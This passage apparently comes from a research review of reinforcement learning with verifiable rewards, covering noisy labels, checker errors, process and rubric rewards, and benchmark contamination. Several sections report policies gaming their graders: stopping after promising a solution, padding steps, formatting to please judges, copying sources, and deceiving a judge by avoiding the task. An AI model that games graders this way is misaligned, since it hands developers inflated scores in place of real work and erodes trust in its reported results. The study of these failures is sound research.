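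J was zero or negative for all of these questions, but accuracy didn't collapse as it did in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The trained model did slightly better than the untrained one with a single attempt, but worse with several. Accuracy probably didn't collapse because each label rewarded one particular mistake, which doesn't carry over to other problems. The flipped code scores rewarded failure in general, and a policy can learn to write broken code for any prompt.

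Training on randomly chosen labels did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Rollouts almost never match a random number, but when exactly one in a group of 16 does, it gets an advantage of +3.87, which may have taught the policy to guess.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with SQL database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

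### What explains the disagreement

El Mansouri and colleagues found the widest range of losses. They flipped the scores of individual responses to mathematics problems in experiments on five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The table compares their results at J = 0.7 with those of the other studies.

| Study | Type of error | Share affected | Loss against clean training |
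|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Scores of whole groups reversed | 10% | 0.6 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Single responses or tests reversed | 10% | 3.0–4.6 points |
| Lv and colleagues | Scores of whole questions reversed | 40% | 3.8 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single responses flipped | 10% of wrong, 20% of right | 1.8–12.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Labels that match the model's mistakes | 10% | 1.5 points |
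| Zhu and Kang | Labels that match the model's mistakes | 100% | 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in SQL | 62% | 5.7–12.1 points |

Part of the conflict between the two papers comes from how their titles describe similar losses. With half the labels wrong, the modified training algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. Lv and colleagues reported a loss of 3.8 points with grades reversed on 40 percent of questions. They consider that small next to a total gain of about 70 points, while Zhu and Kang consider their loss serious because they compare it with what clean data would have achieved.

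The type of error explains much of the remaining difference between results. Persistent errors don't average out, and errors in single responses add a training signal to groups that should have none. The earlier study looked so favourable because its dataset contained hidden correct labels. This doesn't explain the other results that showed tolerance, because in those studies the researchers reversed the scores themselves.

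Gupta and Joshi suggest that some of the larger losses came from the training setup of El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a fixed number of passes through the data, penalized drift from the reference model and did not use clipping. Clipping caps how much credit an update can gain by moving a token's probability. The evidence is stronger for some of these three explanations than for others.

When training has a fixed budget, slow learning looks like a lower final accuracy. This could explain the losses at positive J in *Rate or Fate?* and some of those in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. It doesn't explain the results with wrong labels. When every label was wrong, accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then fell, while the model trained on clean labels kept improving until about step 600.

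Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both prove that a drift penalty lowers the accuracy training can reach, and lowers it more when J is small. But the effect should be tiny at the strength used in these experiments. Without GRPO's division, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ has $e^{J/\beta}$ times the starting policy's odds of a right answer. With $\beta = 0.01$ and J = 0.1, the lowest J tested, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, so a policy that starts at 10 percent accuracy would end above 99.9 percent. The penalty also can't explain why Zhu and Kang disagree with the studies that found training more tolerant of noise, since none of them used one.

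In a short test with Llama-3.2-1B under noisy scores, the two standard forms of clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points, but very tight clipping lowered it. The test had no run with clean scores, so we can't tell whether clipping protects against noise or improves training in general.

Some model families tolerate noise better than others, but which ones do varies between studies. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Qwen models tolerated noise well, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when grades were reversed on 30 percent of questions, even though J was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found the opposite. With 30 percent false positives and 40 percent false negatives, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The same Llama model lost more, 1.8 points, at a lower noise level. Each figure appears to come from a single run, so chance may account for some of these differences.

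### Right answers that checkers reject

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

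Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 responses that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these cases found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

During training with GRPO, about 20 percent of rollouts were right answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50 percent of the prompts, while language models judging the rollouts found none for only 35 percent. So for about 15 percent of prompts, the checker rejected every rollout even though the policy had solved the problem at least once. These groups are valuable because a rare success on a hard problem gets a large advantage.

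Egashira and colleagues found that a policy can learn to avoid a format that the checker always rejects. Here the false negatives stayed common throughout training, perhaps because the accepted form varies by question.

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck rejected answers. This raised pass rates by up to 10 percent on a set of problems whose answers are hard to verify. Gupta and Joshi quote an accuracy of 54.5 percent with the false negatives repaired and 51.8 percent without. The second check adds information because it can identify right answers that the first one rejected.

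### Corrections that use the error rates

Another approach leaves the checker alone and adjusts its scores. If the error rates are known, El Mansouri and colleagues replace each score $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, the corrected reward is 1.286 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail. The average reward is then $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker.

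In standard GRPO this correction changes nothing, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo it. The full method therefore divides by an estimate of the spread that error-free scores would have. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. That gives the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty, but it doesn't help identify which scores are wrong.

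Designers have to estimate the grader's error rates. To do this, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20 percent of the data and created wrong answers by altering right ones. With two existing reward models as graders, applying the correction to Dr. GRPO raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. A policy's own mistakes may be more convincing than the altered answers, in which case the method would underestimate false positives.

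Some of the gains could be due to chance. The researchers tested the GRPO version of the correction, which should change nothing, and accuracy was 72.8 percent with it and 76.5 percent without any correction, so two runs with the same advantages can apparently differ by almost 4 points. In some tests with artificial noise, the corrected model did better than the one trained on clean scores, by 71.0 to 65.7 percent in one case. The correction can't recover more information than clean scores contain, so something else must have helped, such as the extra weight on the reward.

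The method assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and the experiments use one pair of error rates for all questions. Wrong answer keys break this assumption. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction by Cai and colleagues and gave it the true share of wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. On the SQL examples, the correction remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind training on corrected data. J was 1 for questions with a correct key and zero or negative for the others, and an average error rate doesn't show which questions are in each group.

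## Does grading the reasoning or using a rubric remove the shortcuts?

Grading the reasoning can reduce shortcuts, but no method tested so far removes them. A grader that reads the whole solution has information that an answer checker lacks and that correcting the checker's scores cannot recover. But such a grader is usually a language model, and the policy can learn to get high scores from it without doing the task.

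Researchers have tried three main approaches. Process rewards score each step of the solution. Rubric rewards score the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. Filters keep the answer checker's reward and use step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on.

### Matching the steps of a reference solution

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a very simple process reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school word problems that come with worked solutions, and a program checked which of the policy's intermediate calculations matched the reference. The process score was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They mixed it with the usual pass/fail score for the answer:

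$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

A solution in which three of four steps match but the answer is wrong would score 0.75 with $\lambda = 1$, 0.375 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0 with $\lambda = 0$.

| Weight on the steps ($\lambda$) | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
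| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |

Scoring only the steps gave the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. (According to the paper's abstract, this scoring improved the validity of the steps, but the results table shows the opposite.) The policy wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Of its steps, 64 percent matched the reference, compared with 77 percent after training on answers alone, even though the policy was rewarded for matching steps.

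The validity figures come from 45 questions and each policy from a single run, so the ranking of the mixtures is uncertain. The higher accuracy may also come more from partial credit than from better supervision of the reasoning. With five rollouts per question and a weak model, pass/fail scoring often gives every rollout in a group the same score, which leaves no training signal from that group.

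Here, a small weight on the steps ($\lambda = 0.1$) lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with no process reward. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that weighting the steps helped on logic problems. After training on final answers alone, performance on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, was worse than before training. A weight of 0.2 on the steps restored performance.

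### Turning step scores into one number

Most problems have no reference steps, so developers use a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step. GRPO normally needs one number per rollout, so the step scores have to be combined, and the rule for combining them determines what the policy can exploit.

Suppose a process reward model gives the four steps of a flawed solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The policy could add six steps that restate earlier results and score 0.95 each, or it could write one harmless sentence, also scored 0.95, and stop.

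| Rule | Flawed solution | With six restatements added | One harmless sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 2.70 | 8.40 | 0.95 |

Each rule rewards padding, saying almost nothing, or both. Policies have learned to do both in practice.

Ye and colleagues, in *Beyond Correctness*, added the average step score to the answer reward as a baseline for their own method. The policy's responses became long and repetitive, and its accuracy was lower than with the answer reward alone. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems using only a process reward model's score. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the lowest-score rule, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, but accuracy was zero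 because the policy had learned to stop after announcing that it would solve the problem.

The other process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success, so its last score served as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. Low accuracy on AIME problems isn't surprising for such a small model, and training with an answer checker might not have raised it either, but it is worrying that the reward rose so much while accuracy stayed low.

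To find out what had earned the reward, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. By this measure, 43 percent of the gain came from style. The other 57 percent survived rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better mathematics, because nearly all the answers were still wrong.

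Tests on ordinary solutions gave little warning of this. Rephrasing the solutions changed a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. In another test, deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's average score by only 0.07. A grader whose scores depend so little on the question is probably checking whether each step looks acceptable, not whether it helps answer the question. That may be why an empty promise to solve the problem scored so well.

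In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the product of the step scores as the only reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 10.0 percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.8 percent for ordinary GRPO. This large drop did not occur at 7 billion parameters, where the same setup averaged 40.9 percent and GRPO 42.0 percent.

They also scored responses to hard problems with a second process reward model that was not used in this training. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 from its own grader and 0.03 from the second one. The policy trained with their alternative method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, with about the same accuracy. The first policy had apparently learned to produce responses that its own grader in particular scored highly.

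### Choosing rollouts instead of rewarding steps

A filter reduces this risk because a high step score earns no extra reward. Ye and colleagues built one called PROF. For each problem, the policy samples more rollouts than training will use, and an answer checker sorts them into right and wrong. Each rollout with $H$ steps gets the score

$$s = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^h - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[H = 1 \text{ or } H \ge H_\lambda]$$

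where $r^h$ is the score of step $h$. The last term subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from solutions with only one step or at least $H_\lambda$ steps, which discourages both exploits in the table.

The filter then keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as far as possible. If six of eight rollouts are right and training will use four, the filter keeps the two right answers with the best-scored reasoning and both wrong ones. When there are too many wrong answers, one version picks among them at random and another drops those whose steps scored well. GRPO then trains on the remaining rollouts with the ordinary pass/fail reward.

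The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Policy | Answer reward only | Step scores added to the reward | Filter on right answers | Filter on right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The filter on right answers improved accuracy for all three models, while adding the same kind of step score to the reward lowered it. Filtering takes more computation per update because the policy generates rollouts that training then discards. PROF still scored almost 2 points higher than GRPO when Ye and colleagues matched the computation.

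The effect on the reasoning is less impressive. In a sample from the 7-billion-parameter model before training, discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 65.88 percent of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50 percent expected from discarding half at random. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 26.28 percent to about 18 percent, and about two thirds of the discarded answers were sound. After training, Claude found flaws in 6 percent of the filtered policy's correct answers and in 8 percent of those from ordinary GRPO. If these figures are comparable with the 26 percent before training, ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement.

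The filter also can't help when only one rollout passes. In the fraction problem from the beginning, one of the eight rollouts reached 14 by doubling 7 for no reason. No other rollout got the right answer, so the filter keeps this one. In a group cut to four, the unsound solution gets an advantage of $\sqrt{3} \approx +1.73$.

Agrawal and colleagues use step scores in the opposite situation, when every rollout fails. That is common, since 45.6 percent of the prompts in the MATH training set earned their smaller model no reward at all before training. If a group contains both passes and failures, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. If all the rollouts fail, each step $j$ of rollout $i$ gets the sum of the process scores from that step onward:

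$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of steps, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums over the whole group. A step's credit therefore depends on the quality of what follows it.

The paper reports average relative gains of about 20 and 12 percent for its two model sizes, but small starting scores inflate relative gains. In percentage points, average accuracy rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Restricting the step scores to failed groups mattered more than the choice of formula. This restriction raised the product rule's accuracy on the smaller model from 10.0 to 26.7 percent, close to VeriGate's 27.8. Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, reached 26.6.

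Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every $c_{i,j}$, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This doesn't rule out padding, because a stylistic habit that adds 0.1 to every step's score raises the sum at the first step by 1.0 in a ten-step solution but only by 0.4 in a four-step one. VeriGate also doesn't penalize correct answers reached by unsound reasoning, because the answer checker alone determines the rewards once one rollout passes.

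*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related method. It adds a process bonus to the usual advantage and shifts the bonuses for wrong answers so that they average zero. Wrong answers with better reasoning therefore get larger bonuses than those with worse reasoning, but wrong answers as a group gain nothing from fluent writing.

### A rubric for each problem

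Mang and colleagues graded the whole solution instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria targeting the kinds of unsound answer they had catalogued. A rubric might require the solution to check that a division is allowed, or to derive each result from earlier steps. The criteria were meant to accept any valid method, not only the reference one.

Gemini also scored a varied set of solutions against these rubrics, from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the scores. This rubric reward model reads the problem, rubric and solution, then writes an analysis and gives a whole-number score. The researchers divided that score by 10 to get the reward.

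The rubric reward model was better than a process reward model at detecting correct answers reached by unsound reasoning. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a detector finds with how often its alarms are right, was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for the process reward model. A small model given only the list of failure types scored 0.55. But 17.6 percent of the correct answers that received full marks from the rubric reward model still had unsound reasoning.

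Training on this reward instead of the final answer raised verified pass@1,024 on AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 62.6 percent, or from about 8 of the 30 problems to about 19. The verified score requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, and its gap from the standard score narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. Miracle Steps, where the right expression appears without a derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50, and unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113.

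Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Longer solutions were somewhat less likely to pass verification.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the grader and verified the final results. A policy that learned Gemini's preferences would therefore get a good verified score even if its reasoning hadn't improved as much. A comparison with human verdicts found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained policy, so this is less likely to explain the whole gain. The rubrics' own contribution is less clear because Mang and colleagues didn't train a policy on Gemini's direct scores, which would have taken about 200 calls per problem at each step instead of one. The new reward also had eleven levels instead of two and came from a much stronger model's judgement, and either difference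 could have helped.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

A rubric reward can fail because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves out something important. The earlier rubric about boric acid, ethanol and benzene illustrates both. If a response only mentions that ethanol is polar, the judge would be wrong to credit it with explaining the difference between the solvents. If a response meets all seven criteria but also invents a solubility figure, even an accurate judge would give it full marks, because no criterion covers invented figures.

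Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. For judge error, they compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the importance-weighted share of these criteria that all three judges on the stronger panel rejected. Because rejection had to be unanimous, the rate probably understates judge error.

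| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, nearly two thirds of what the policy was newly rewarded for was wrong by the panel's standard. That share rose by almost the same amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weaker judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still rising at the end of the run with the stronger judge.

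The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar proportions: they accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement, credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted something on the same topic as a match for a specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix was almost identical and hardly changed during training. So the policy apparently produced more and more text of the kind that judges tend to credit too generously, rather than discovering one particular trick.

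### When the rubric leaves something out

The stronger judge reduced the first problem, but not enough to make the responses better overall. For the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained policy with the same model before this training. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

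They also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The rubric-free judges preferred the earlier model in all four main runs. In the closest run, on science questions with the stronger judge, the trained policy won 37.6 percent of comparisons.

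A likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward responses for what they contain. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight was on presence criteria, which reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 percent was on criteria about false or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The responses also grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

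This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on a rubric that gave more weight to errors. The rubric-free judges may also just penalize long answers, since conciseness declined the most, but that wouldn't explain the increase in false claims. Better judges can't fix this kind of failure, because they would more accurately apply the same incomplete rubric.

The missing criteria are also hard to write, because a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer can be wrong. This may be one reason the mathematics rubrics worked better. They targeted known types of faulty reasoning, and an error in a derivation usually violates one of the rubric's requirements.

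### Judges that reason before they score

A judge could also make fewer mistakes if it reasoned before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against each smaller judge and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

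Policies trained against the direct judges kept gaining reward while their gold-standard scores began to fall. Giving those judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not prevent the decline. Policies trained against reasoning judges got very high gold-standard scores, even on new prompts. Before policy training, the two kinds of judge had differed only slightly in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, so that test was a poor guide to how they would behave as graders.

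When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judge by avoiding the task and adding text that made this look appropriate. This happened even though the judge's instructions included a rule and formatting safeguards against responses written to win high scores. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades the Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, a policy with only 8 billion parameters won about 90 percent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

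Reasoning judges were therefore better by the study's own measure, but that measure had failed. The small judges needed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning as training data to work well, so they may have learned to make the same mistakes. If so, a policy that learned to fool them would also fool GPT-OSS-120B. The same concern applies to the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used GPT-OSS-120B as its stronger judge. The exploitation rate with that judge stayed flat in their runs, but it could still rise with longer training or on a different kind of task.

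### Why errors among the highest scores matter most

Some grading errors do more harm than others, and *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much they do at each score level. It considers training that maximises reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

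Suppose that scores and true quality are both percentile ranks among the starting model's responses, from 0 to 1. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response that gets the score $u$. The average true quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores. With $\beta = 0.2$, the top tenth of scores gets 40 percent of the weight and the bottom half gets 8 percent.

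A perfect grader would raise average quality from 0.50 to 0.81. A grader that ranks the better half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the worse half would still raise it to 0.79. A grader that reverses only the better half would raise it to 0.63. Reversing the better half reduces the gain by about twelve times as much as reversing the worse half.

The formula also explains why exploits are so harmful, since an exploit is a poor response with one of the highest scores. But the theory assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. A judge that favours a certain style violates this assumption. The result also describes the best policy under the penalty, and real training may never reach that policy.

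Zhang and colleagues used this result to improve rubrics. They had GPT-4.1 write an initial rubric from the prompt alone. They then scored responses from strong models, gave GPT-4.1 the two best, and asked it to add or refine criteria to distinguish the two. Repeating this with varied responses produced rubrics that focus on differences between good answers.

A policy trained on the initial medical rubrics won 21.7 percent of comparisons with a stronger model, and one trained on the refined rubrics won 34.4 percent. In longer runs, both win rates fell, but the decline began after about 160 steps with the refined rubrics, compared with about 60 with the initial ones.

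Even the refined rubrics were poor at ranking strong responses against each other. They agreed with the reference preference on 47.9 percent of pairs of strong responses, up from 40.3 percent, and on 69.8 percent of pairs of weak ones. Ties counted as mistakes, so a score below 50 percent doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than chance. Rubrics refined with less varied responses did slightly better on the strong pairs, at 49.2 percent, but produced a weaker policy, so accuracy on strong pairs, at least as this test measures it, isn't the only thing that affects the policy.

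### Repairs before, during and after training

Other methods make the rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step. This makes it riskier for the policy to rely on a few generously graded criteria, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

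To compare such methods, researchers need cases where they know the judge's flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge, much as Egashira and colleagues planted defects in an arithmetic checker. This lets them see when the policy's reward starts to diverge from the real quality of its output, and study which biases are easy to discover and which are easy to exploit.

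GRAFT, a method from October 2026, deals with cheating that still happens during training. It confines what the policy learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers can remove afterwards. If the detector misses an exploit, the policy learns it in the parameters that remain, and if it flags honest work, removing the extra parameters may discard something useful. Exploits of an incomplete rubric are particularly hard to detect, because a long answer that meets every criterion but contains a few false claims doesn't look like cheating.

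## Why can benchmark scores rise when the work has not improved?

A benchmark score also comes from a grader, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a training reward. The benchmark's grader may have the same weakness as the training grader, the model may have seen the questions before, or the gain may be due to chance. Some graders score the untrained model so highly that they can't measure an improvement. Even without these problems, a score may cover only part of what users want.

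### When training and testing share a grader

A test with new questions is not independent of training if the same grader scores both. Su (2026) reports an accidental example in *When the Judge Gets Played*. In a series of 16 GRPO runs with small models, one policy, Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o graded its answers against the answer key. GPT-4o also graded the policy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, and the policy's score there rose from about 5 to about 95 percent after about 400 training steps.

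The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", but it hadn't learned more facts. On a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 percent of the policy's answers, but only 6.7 percent contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0 percent before training. Su doesn't explain why 31.3 percent is so far below the 95 percent on the training curve. About 85 percent of the accepted answers lacked the reference answer. GPT-4o gave almost the same verdicts each of the five times it graded the answers, so the errors weren't random.

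To test the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o and GPT-5 reformat the answers without changing their content. GPT-4o then graded them again.

| Policy | Test | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on mixed tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
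| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on mixed tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's reformatting raised SimpleQA scores by 10 to 12 points. On HotpotQA, it raised the other policies' scores but lowered the exploiting policy's score by 4 points, perhaps because that policy's own format already suited the judge. The gains may overstate the effect of formatting, because the rewriting models may have corrected some answers and Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer. The 85 percent figure is stronger evidence because it comes from the policy's own answers.

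Copying can similarly raise a score when a model answers questions from retrieved documents. A common measure, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the documents. As *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) points out, a copied sentence is always supported, so a model can raise this score by copying more. If a user asks when a bridge opened, four copied sentences about its architect would get full marks for faithfulness without answering the question. A benchmark that measures faithfulness this way would record more copying as an improvement.

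Penalties for copying, or for drifting from the starting model, only led policies to other shortcuts. The study's alternative gives credit for a sentence only if the policy wrote it itself, the documents support it and it adds information beyond the question. In the median case, policies trained this way wrote 46 percent more supported sentences of their own and made fewer errors, according to an independent judge and human annotators.

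A composite score can hide a loss of this kind. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical agent trained only on final answers became more accurate but relied less on the evidence it retrieved. Its composite score rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because gains in three of the qualities it covers outweighed losses in two. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, this agent's accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for an agent also rewarded for using the evidence. The first agent was apparently answering mostly from memory, which would have made its answers harder for a doctor to check against the sources.

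Judges without an answer key can also share a more basic weakness: they accept too many wrong answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), policies earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". One judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. Answering therefore earned 0.7 to 0.8 on average, more than saying "I don't know", and the policies learned to answer everything. On a benchmark scored by the same judge, this would look like success. The researchers avoided that by recalculating the reward with an answer key and an audit by a stronger model.

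Like RLVR, final-answer benchmarks ignore the reasoning behind an answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that RLVR therefore teaches models to guess an answer and check it. Final-answer benchmarks can't distinguish that shortcut from a derivation. The conjecture about RLVR is untested, but the gap that Mang and colleagues found between standard and verified pass@k shows how much a final-answer score can leave out.

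Changing the judge is a partial remedy. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to take notes on long documents, reports that its policies often exploited the training judge in early experiments. The team then screened answers for signs of this and used a larger judge for the final evaluation. However, both judges are Qwen models, so they may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained policies that fooled even a judge from another company.

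Changing the judge can also change which model appears better. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study with 30 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 led another model by 0.10 when Haiku was also the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the difference was −0.02, and the confidence interval included zero.

### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards shouldn't teach a model anything, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn them. J is then zero, and the theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts that accuracy will drift. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

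Researchers have proposed three explanations. Qwen may have memorised the test questions, the algorithm's clipping may reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, or the model may be strong enough to improve under almost any training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorisation by giving models only the beginning of each question. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers *n* greater than 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Qwen2.5-7B, given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question word for word and gave the right answer, 7, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

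The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing its first 60 percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 questions when given only part of each one. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included the older benchmarks.

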